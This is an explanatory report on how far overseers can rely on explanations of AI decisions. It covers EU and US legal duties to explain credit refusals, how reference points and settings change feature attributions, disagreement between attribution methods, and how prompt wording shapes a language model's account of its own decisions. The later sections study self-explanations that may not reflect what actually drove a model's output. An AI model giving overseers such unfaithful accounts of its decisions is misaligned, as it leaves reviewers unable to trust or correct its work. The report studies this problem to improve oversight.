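# How reliable explanations of AI decisions are for the people who oversee them

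## What explanations of AI decisions are, and what the law asks of them

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output, such as refusing a loan, flagging a scan or giving an exam answer four points out of ten. The field that builds such accounts, explainable AI, exists because many models are too large and complex for anyone to work out the reason for an output by inspecting their parts, yet somebody still has to judge whether the output is right. Software can now produce an explanation for almost any output, but how far the people responsible for a system can rely on that explanation is much less settled. It depends on details that the explanation rarely includes, such as exactly what the method computed and which version of the system it was applied to.

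### The model, the system and four kinds of explanation

Mathematically, a model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). For a lender, x might be a list of numbers such as the applicant's income, debts and years at their current address, and f(x) might be the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. A language model is also a function, which takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text.

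A loan decision depends on more than the model f. The lender also uses a database that supplies the applicant's debts, perhaps a rule that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and a threshold t. If the model is a language model, there are also written instructions, filters and tools. The deployed system is the model together with all these parts, in the version in use. In the simplest case, it refuses the loan when f(x) < t, so two lenders with the same model and different thresholds can give the same person different answers.

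Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who scores 0.58, when the threshold is 0.62 and the average applicant scores 0.70. Four different things could count as an explanation of the refusal.

A feature attribution gives a number for how much each input contributed to the output: "Compared with the average applicant, your debts took 0.11 off the score, your recent move took off 0.05, and your income added 0.04." These numbers add up to the difference between the average applicant's score of 0.70 and this applicant's score of 0.58. Several widely used methods produce numbers that add up in this way. The average applicant is the baseline, the reference point for the comparison.

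A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as "With 2,000 euros less debt, you would have got the loan." It gives the applicant something to act on but doesn't show how much weight each input carried.

If the lender uses a language model, the model can also produce a self-explanation, which is its own account in words, such as "I recommended refusal because the debts are high for this income." People also often read a language model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, as an explanation of that answer.

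Finally, a researcher with access to the model can describe its internals, meaning the computation that turns x into f(x): "A component that responds to recent changes of address was strongly active and pushed the score down."

All four sentences are local explanations because each concerns one output for one input. The next applicant may need a different explanation. A claim such as "debts count for more than income across all our applicants" concerns the model as a whole. Attributions and counterfactuals are also usually post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate step produces them after the output, for a model that people cannot interpret directly. A scorecard needs no such step because anyone can add up the points. The reasoning trace is harder to classify because it comes before the answer, but this order does not establish that the trace caused the answer.

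An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the model did, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. High debt is a plausible reason for refusing a loan, but if the model would have given this applicant the same score with no debt, the explanation is unfaithful. Conversely, the explanation that the score fell because the applicant filled in the form at three in the morning may sound absurd but be accurate. Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but to judge faithfulness they need to compare the explanation with the model in some way.

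### Who the overseers are

An overseer is a person who must judge, correct or stop an AI system. The three main kinds differ in both what they can look at and what they decide.

Case reviewers, such as loan officers, doctors or examiners, handle individual outputs. They typically see the file, the output and whatever explanation the screen displays, and decide whether to accept the result, override it or pass it on. Outside auditors and regulators decide whether the system complies with the rules and may stay in use. They see what the company gives them, which may be documents, a sample of past decisions or, less often, a way to submit test cases. The developer's safety staff can open the model, read its logs and rerun it on altered inputs, and they decide whether to release, restrict, retrain or withdraw it. Of the three groups, case reviewers see the most explanations and are the least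 able to test them, and only the safety staff can routinely check an explanation against the model.

Explanations meet only part of what oversight requires. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which a tired or drunk reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. An explanation bears directly on the overseer's knowledge, but does little for a reviewer who cannot override the decision.

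In the same work, Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test individually, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for, among other things, insight into the system's abilities and how it reached its decisions. This kind of overseer therefore wants explanations, but will have to read them under time pressure.

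### The European right to an explanation

Most legal duties to explain are owed to the person a decision affects, and overseers enforce those duties. The main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law of 2016. When a company makes a decision solely by automated means and it has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR does not define this phrase, and lawyers argued for years over whether it amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the recitals, the non-binding preamble.

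The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that argument in favour of the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, the firm gave her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019. The firm added nothing, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had met its obligation.

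According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information CK received, including the score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. If that is right, the firm had explained a different result from the one that lost her the contract.

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The company must give the explanation in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, even if the computation is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision. The right exists because people need the reasons for a decision in order to state their view and contest it, as Article 22(3) entitles them to do.

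An expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed that the firm disclose the data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a bare formula nor a description of every computational step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy the duty. It added that, for profiling like this, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not call it that.

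Many different changes to an application can turn a refusal into an approval, and the judgment does not settle which of them the company should report. More seriously, the words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, but the judgment gives no test of faithfulness. The Viennese court had asked whether the information must allow the person to determine if it was accurate, and its expert had suggested making this possible with a list of the scores that the same rule produced over the six months before and after CK's own. The Court of Justice imposed no such check, but it did say that if the national court finds a difference between the actual result and the one the company communicated, the company must explain it.

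Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain a decision. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's case by case. A national law that excludes access as a rule is incompatible with the GDPR. As an outside overseer, the authority or court may therefore see much more than the applicant.

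### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems by their level of risk, deals with overseers more directly. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make its operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system can understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, correctly interpret its output with the interpretation tools available, and disregard, override or stop it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide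 one. Since the GDPR now covers decisions taken solely by automated means, Article 86 will probably matter most where a human makes the final decision using an AI output.

None of the three articles specifies a method of explanation or a level of accuracy that an explanation must reach. They set the standard only through the words "sufficiently", "correctly" and "meaningful", so an overseer could receive a feature attribution, a paragraph of prose or a bar chart under the same wording.

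Most of this does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Credit assessment is in the first group, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives that group's original date as 2 August 2026. A system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to public authorities. A credit model put on the market before December 2027 could therefore be used by a private lender for years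 without having to comply with Article 13 or 14, as long as its design does not change significantly.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The article is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, which suggests it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But it applies to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the first of the postponed sections. It is therefore debatable whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

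### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The current rule is in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses credit must give applicants the specific, principal reasons or tell them of their right to those reasons. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

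The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains the standard in more detail, and parts of it closely match the technical distinctions above. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment. Faithfulness therefore takes precedence over plausibility. The comments also cover the whole decision system, not just the model. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the application after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If a factor such as bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor.

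In other respects the standard requires little. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Lenders also have a wide choice of methods for selecting the factors. A lender may pick those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or it may use the average of everyone who applied. The two methods can give different answers, and a notice based on either would comply. Suppose that an applicant earns 20 points for debts and 10 for length of residence. People near the pass mark average 32 and 18, while all applicants average 30 and 25. The first method gives shortfalls of 12 and 8, which puts debts first, and the second gives shortfalls of 10 and 15, which puts residence first.

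The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex algorithms. It concluded that a lender may not use a model if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. A note added that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Some critics argue that post-hoc explanations cannot meet the law's aims at all. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) dealt with the sample forms that lenders use for their notices.

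Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and lists them in *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons: a new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, a reduction in enforcement, and the view that nobody had relied on the guidance in a way that compelled keeping it. None of these is an objection to the circulars' conclusions about algorithms, and the notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

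The duty still applies because it rests on the statute and Regulation B. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* reports that a later amendment of the regulation concerned other matters, namely disparate impact (neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group), the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs. But lenders and examiners no longer have the bureau's express statement that a post-hoc explanation needs to be validated before anyone treats it as the reason for a decision.

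### Where an explanation can fail an overseer

An explanation can go wrong for an overseer at three points, and a legally adequate one can go wrong at any of them.

The correct explanation of a decision depends partly on the question asked. As the two American methods show, "Why did this applicant score below the average applicant?" and "Why did this applicant score below those who just passed?" have different correct answers. A case reviewer who sees only a ranked list of factors will usually not know which question it answers.

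Reviewers can also misread an explanation. One that gives only "length of residence" as a factor leaves them to guess the direction and size of its effect. Even an exact finding can fit several accounts of how the model works, and a reviewer who settles on the most natural one may have no evidence against the others.

The last is the system that the explanation describes. If the Viennese court was right about the facts, CK received an explanation of a favourable score, but the decision about her was based on a different profile. A lender can unintentionally mislead its own reviewers in the same way if it explains last month's model, or explains the score when the decision came from the bankruptcy rule.

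## How the question put to an attribution method changes its answer

A loan officer who asks why a model refused an applicant usually has a comparison in mind. She may wonder why it refused this applicant when it approved others on the same salary, or why it refused him this year after approving him last year. A feature attribution reflects at most one of these comparisons, and whoever set up the software chose which one, perhaps unknowingly, by keeping the default settings.

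### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing (the fact) happened instead of another (the foil). People often leave the foil unspoken, which makes it easy to answer the wrong question.

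Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) retells a story that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used to show how an answer depends on the question. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them.

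The philosopher Peter Lipton made the idea into a rule, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q", meaning a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller illustrates this with a program that labels a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers, wings and feet are all reasons for the label, but magpies have them too, so they don't help someone who asks why the program chose crow rather than magpie. That person needs to be told that magpies have white colouring.

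Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a longer fact. Lipton replied that the longer question demands far more. To explain why a barn burned down and did not stay standing, you would have to list every cause of the fire, including oxygen, and then explain why barns normally don't burn, but someone who asks why this barn burned only wants to hear about the cigarette in the hay.

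Temple has a point about decisions with two outcomes. If the lender refused someone, it did not approve them, so adding "rather than approved" narrows nothing down. The contrast becomes useful when it is with a particular case. Miller distinguishes "rather than" questions, where the foil is hypothetical, from "but" questions, which contrast two things that happened, such as "Why did the lender refuse her but approve her neighbour?" Most attribution methods compare the input with another input, so their results are closer to answers to "but" questions. A counterfactual explanation keeps the same applicant and changes the outcome, so it is closer to an answer to a "rather than" question.

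### The reference point

Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, income and debts, both in units of 10,000 euros:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debts

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 2 scores 0, so the lender refuses her. In a linear model like this one, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value.

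At the lender's city branch, approved applicants have an average income of 5 and average debts of 1.5. Measured against these averages, the applicant's income contributes 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 and her debts contribute −3 × (2 − 1.5) = −1.5. At the rural branch, approved applicants have an average income of 3.5 and average debts of 0.5. Measured against those averages, her income contributes −1 and her debts contribute −4.5.

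| Reference (income, debts) | Score of the reference | Contribution of income | Contribution of debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| City branch (5, 1.5) | 5.5 | −4 | −1.5 |
| Rural branch (3.5, 0.5) | 5.5 | −1 | −4.5 |
| All zeros (0, 0) | 0 | +6 | −6 |

The applicant is 5.5 points behind both branches, but the main reason for her refusal is her income when she is compared with the city branch and her debts when she is compared with the country branch. Neither attribution is wrong, since dividing each contribution by the difference in that input gives the same weights in both cases, 2 for income and −3 for debts. The two methods that American lenders may use to pick their reasons for a refusal can also give different answers, because they use different comparisons.

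*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind attribution methods, lists the references in common use, including the average of the data, a sample of past cases and, for images, a blurred copy. Many gradient-based implementations use zeros, as in the last row of the table. This compares the applicant with someone who has no income and no debts. Her income, the main reason against her in the city, now counts in her favour. The lender would also refuse this imaginary person, so the attribution compares one refusal with another and can't explain why she was on the wrong side of the threshold. In an image, zeros usually mean a black picture, so a black pixel gets a contribution of zero even if the model relies on it.

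### Several counterfactuals for one refusal

A counterfactual explanation doesn't require choosing a reference, because it starts from the applicant's own data, but someone must still choose which change to report. The applicant needs one more point, which she can get by raising her income by 5,000 euros (0.5 units) or by cutting her debts by about 3,333 euros (a third of a unit). Many combinations also work, such as half of each change.

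The usual choice is the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how one measures it. If only one input may change, reducing her debt is a smaller change in euros than raising her income. As a percentage of their current levels, the two changes are equal, at about 17% each. By straight-line distance, the smallest change combines about 1,540 euros more income with 2,310 euros less debt. None of these measures accounts for whether she can get a pay rise more easily than she can repay a loan.

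The counterfactual can also seem to contradict the attribution when both are correct. If the lender uses the city branch as its reference, it will tell her that income was the main reason for the refusal, but it may then advise her to reduce her debts. Her income accounts for most of the gap between her and the city's approved applicants, but she only has to reach the threshold, and she can gain each point with fewer euros by reducing her debts than by raising her income.

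### Dividing the credit when inputs interact

Attribution is easy in the loan model because income has the same effect whatever the debts are. In most complex models, the inputs interact. For example, debts might matter only for people on low incomes, and then there is no obvious way to divide the effect between income and debts.

The most popular rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. In an attribution, the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and let d be the number of inputs. The Shapley value of input i is

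φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when input i joins the set. The first is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the members of S come before i when the inputs arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change that an input makes on arrival, over all possible orders.

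Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the contributions add up to the whole gap, interchangeable inputs get equal contributions, an input that never changes v gets zero, and the contributions for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of each game's contributions. This theorem is the main reason people regard the method as the principled choice. But it applies to any v, so it doesn't help in choosing which v to use.

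Sarpong and Commey show the effect with the model f = x₁ × x₂ and a case where both inputs are 1. If the reference is (0, 0), changing x₁ to 1 first leaves the output at 0, and then changing x₂ raises it to 1, so x₂ gets the credit. In the reverse order, x₁ gets the credit, and averaging the two orders gives each input ½. If the reference is (1, 0), x₁ already has its final value, so x₂ gets the full 1.

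Integrated Gradients, another common method, reaches the same answers here by a different route. It moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the case x and adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, because with 20 inputs there are more than a million sets S. The SHAP software family therefore includes several shortcuts. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to get exact values quickly. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of the sets and fits a weighted regression to the results, so two runs on the same case can differ slightly. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate the values for neural networks.

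### Which output number to explain

The applicant is more interested in the decision than in the score, which has been the output so far. Suppose the output is instead 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, with the city branch as the reference. Lowering income from 5 to 3 while leaving debts at 1.5 gives a score of 1.5, which is still an approval. Raising debts to 2 while leaving income at 5 gives 4, also an approval. Only the two changes together lead to a refusal, so income and debts each get −½. Using the rural branch as the reference gives the same result, although switching branches reversed the ranking for the score.

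When a classifier has more than two possible outputs, the number being attributed can include the foil. Suppose a classifier gives a bird a crow score, to which its beak contributes 3 and its plumage 1, and a magpie score, to which its beak contributes 3 and its plumage −2. Attributing the crow score puts the beak first, but attributing the crow score minus the magpie score gives the beak 0 and the plumage 3, because the Shapley values for a difference are the difference of the Shapley values. This follows Lipton's rule by applying the same method to a different output number.

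For a language model, there is a wider choice of what to explain. Sarpong and Commey mention the score of a single token (a word or piece of a word), the probability of a whole sequence, and the correctness of the answer. They consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem.

### How to fill in absent inputs

A model with two inputs needs two numbers and can't run on one, so v(S) requires a rule for the inputs outside S. The two main rules are

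interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

where E means the average. The interventional rule keeps the known inputs and fills in the rest with values from the reference data, whether or not they fit together. The conditional rule averages only over cases that share the known values. If income is known, it fills in the debts that people on that income typically have.

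The two rules agree when the inputs are independent, but they can differ widely when the inputs are dependent. For example, a model f = x₁ might also receive x₂, an exact copy of x₁, and ignore it. Both inputs equal 4 in this case and average 0 overall. Under either rule, v is 0 with no inputs present and 4 with x₁ alone or with both. The rules differ only in v({x₂}). The interventional rule replaces x₁ with its average, which gives 0. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 4 implies x₁ = 4, so the output is 4. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are therefore 4 and 0 under the interventional rule, and 2 and 2 under the conditional rule.

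If an overseer wants to know whether the model uses x₂, the interventional values are the right ones, because they give x₂, which the model ignores, a value of zero. The conditional values measure how much each input reveals about the output, which can also matter. Suppose x₂ is a characteristic that the law forbids the lender to consider, and x₁ is a permitted input that tracks it exactly. The interventional value of zero correctly shows that the formula leaves out x₂, but only the conditional value of 2 hints that x₁ is a perfect proxy for it.

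Researchers disagree about which rule should be standard. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional rule for almost every purpose, because the conditional rule treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional rule for risk management, objecting that the interventional rule runs the model on combinations of input values that never occur in the data.

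The same example shows why this objection has merit. In data where x₂ always equals x₁, the models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 give identical outputs for every real case. The interventional values are 4 and 0 for the first, 0 and 4 for the second, and 2 and 2 for the third. They correctly describe three different formulas, but the formulas' outputs differ only on inputs that no applicant will ever have. The conditional values are 2 and 2 for all three. Conditional averages are hard to estimate when there are many inputs, though, so they usually require a second model of how the inputs are related, which can have its own errors.

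For tabular data such as credit files, Sarpong and Commey suggest reporting interventional values by default and discussing conditional ones when inputs are structurally correlated, for example when one column is calculated from another. That seems sensible for someone inspecting a model's formula, but an auditor looking for proxies should probably ask for both kinds of value.

### How to group the inputs

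In the comparison with the rural branch, debts contributed −4.5 and income −1. If the lender's software instead recorded five separate debts, each contributing −0.9, income would rank first, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. A lender that must report its principal reasons for a refusal could then list income first, with the debts listed separately below it.

Adding the five numbers back together solves the problem in a linear model, but not always in other models, because grouping some inputs can change the contribution assigned to the rest. Suppose f = x₁ × x₂ × x₃, every input is 1 and the reference is all zeros. Each input then gets ⅓. If the software treats x₂ and x₃ as a single input, that pair gets ½, and x₁'s share rises from ⅓ to ½.

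The same choice arises for images, where an input can be a pixel or a whole region, and for text, where it can be part of a word, a sentence or a retrieved document. Readers can't directly compare attributions at different levels unless they know how one maps onto the other.

### The disagreement problem

Practitioners mostly encounter these choices indirectly, when two methods give different explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant that the top inputs, their order or their signs differed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

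The researchers turned these descriptions into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, run the model on altered copies of the case and fit a simple linear model to the results. The other four use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. They are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the case), Gradient × Input, and Integrated Gradients. The data came from 4,937 criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset, 1,000 German loan applicants, a collection of news articles and a collection of photographs.

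For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods produced negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the inputs that the other ranked low. Disagreement was stronger on the German loan data, which has 20 inputs, and severe on the news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

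LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the parts of photographs similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail may explain the difference, because the first pair ranked regions and the second pair ranked pixels. But no method ran at both levels, so the difference could equally come from the methods themselves.

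They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies (the paper also gives the number as 24) and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was an option and Gradient × Input only 7.0%. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%) and that one explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favours the plausible explanation over the faithful one. In the study's best-known result, 12 of the 14 participants who said they had met such disagreements in their own work (86%) either used an arbitrary rule of thumb or did not know how to resolve them.

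### Should the methods have agreed?

The study treats disagreement as a sign that some explanations may be misleading. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on the COMPAS data but explained it differently. They argue that it arises mainly because the methods use different reference points, and that there is no reason to expect methods that measure different things to match.

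Attribution methods fall into four groups according to how they use a reference case. Plain gradients measure sensitivity and have no reference. Methods such as Gradient × Input have a built-in reference, usually zero. Integrated Gradients and similar methods let the user pick a reference, and Shapley-based methods average over many. In the loan example, the gradient is 2 for income and −3 for debts whoever the applicant is, so debts always come first. The comparison with the city branch puts income first. The rankings differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the attribution describes a gap between two cases. An overseer who saw both rankings without knowing this might conclude that one method was broken.

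Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account quite well. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from one pair disagreed with methods from the other.

To test the idea, Koenen and Wright trained neural networks on invented data for which they knew the true effect of each input. They did this 200 times with 12 inputs, and checked how closely each method's numbers followed the true effects across 1,000 test cases. Shapley-based methods, and methods that used the average case as their reference, followed them closely, but plain gradients did little better than guessing. In another simulation, the task was to find which 10 of 20 inputs had any effect. Plain gradients were almost perfect at this when the effects were linear, and did better than methods with a single average reference.

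These simulations support a narrower claim than the one about the main cause of disagreement, because the invented data had no correlated inputs and no interactions. Without correlation, the interventional and conditional rules give the same values, so the choice between them could not cause disagreement. The measure of success is also lenient. Switching from the city to the rural reference adds 3 to every applicant's income contribution, so the correlation across applicants stays perfect. Yet the switch reversed the order of the reasons for our applicant. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their comparison ignores such shifts and that the disagreement returns once the numbers become rankings. Case reviewers usually see such a ranking for a single case.

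Another response is to change the model until the methods agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a training penalty for disagreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On a housing dataset, the share of input pairs that both methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not cover, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that consensus does not make a model inherently more interpretable. They expected the penalty to push models towards being linear, but the loan model is perfectly linear and its main reason still depends on the branch.

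### A protocol and a checklist

In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a short procedure for investigating a disagreement between attribution methods. The investigator first checks that both methods explain the same output number and group the inputs in the same way, then compares their references and their rules for absent inputs. Rerunning each method with many more samples or steps then measures how much of the difference is approximation error. The disagreement should be reported as substantive only if it remains after these checks. They reason that a disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings and reveals little about the model.

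The procedure doesn't check whether two methods divide interactions between inputs by the same rule. For f = x₁ × x₂², with both inputs at 1 and zeros as the reference, Shapley values give each input ½, but Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂. This difference comes only from the rules for dividing the interaction, but the procedure would treat it as a substantive disagreement because the output, grouping and reference are the same and both calculations are exact. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey include the path from the reference to the case among the settings that must match, and adding that check would improve the procedure.

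They also propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes an attribution. For the refused applicant, it might look like this:

| What to report | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Model and output number | The linear model's score, not the decision |
| Inputs, grouping and display | Income and total debts, with signs shown |
| Reference | Average approved applicant, city branch |
| Rule for absent inputs | Replace with the reference value |
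| Path or sampling design | All four combinations of the two inputs |
| Mathematical properties | Contributions add up to −5.5 |
| Approximation error | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity checks | Whether the attribution changes when the model's weights are random |
| Faithfulness and stability | How well the contributions predict the effect of altering inputs |
| Known weaknesses | Income and debts may be correlated |

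The first four rows specify the question, and they would fit in a sentence or two beside the chart on a reviewer's screen. The rest are more useful to an auditor or a developer's safety staff, who can rerun the calculation. The checklist is a proposal for researchers, not an accepted standard, and Sarpong and Commey did not test whether it helps anyone make better decisions. It also leaves out counterfactual explanations. A lender that tells the applicant to pay off 3,333 euros of debt would need to add a line stating which changes it considered and how it measured their size.

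## How the wording of a request changes a language model's account of itself

People use ordinary words to ask a language model to explain itself, and those words become part of the input from which the model computes its reply. Its self-explanation has no settings comparable to an attribution method's reference point or grouping of inputs, which an overseer can use to work out what the method's numbers measure.

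### How a language model produces a self-explanation

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model, which reads an applicant's file and recommends refusal. A loan officer types, "Why?" The software keeps no separate record of the model's reasons. The model generates its reply the same way it generated the recommendation, by processing the whole conversation so far, adding one piece of text, and repeating this until the reply is complete.

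Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the two steps with two functions:

Y = f(X, U_Y)

Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

X is the prompt, Y the decision and Z the explanation. U_Y and U_Z are everything else that affects the decision and the explanation respectively, such as tendencies the model learned in training and randomness in how it chooses text. Under the second formula, Z need not name the parts of X that determined Y. If the training data contained many refusals that cited high debts, the model may cite high debts here too, regardless of what determined its decision.

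The formulas also show that the explanation depends on the request. "What worried you about her debts?" presupposes that her debts were a concern, while "Why did you refuse her?" does not. Earlier remarks in the conversation can also affect the explanation, so an officer who has mentioned that the applicant moves house a lot may get an explanation about her moves. If the required format includes a score for every field, the model will score them all, whether or not it used them all.

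Asking a model to explain a decision before stating it can change the decision, because the explanation becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer. When the recommendation comes first, the explanation has to fit a decision already written. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite evidence that asking for explanations can lower a model's accuracy. They add that even spacing and punctuation can alter an answer, and that the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

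Sarkar argues that a language model has no information about its own prediction process, so its self-explanations are unlikely to be real introspection. Even without that information, a model might still have learned something about its own behaviour. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) mentions research in which models had some sense of what they knew, and other research in which they developed accurate models of themselves. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular self-explanation is faithful.

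### Three requests about the same records

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanation depends on the prompt. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. They gave pairs of records from ten datasets to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B. Every prompt asked for a decision, an importance score for each part of the records, and a counterfactual. One prompt only described the task, another also asked the model to reason step by step, and another included ten worked examples.

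Robust explanations would rank the fields in much the same order under all three prompts. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For Claude and Llama it was often between 0 and 0.5. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, which for a record with six fields would mean that the rankings from two prompts agreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of fields. These differences don't prove that any one ranking was unfaithful, since step-by-step reasoning may change how the model reaches its decision. But a reviewer who sees only one ranking can't tell how much of it comes from the prompt.

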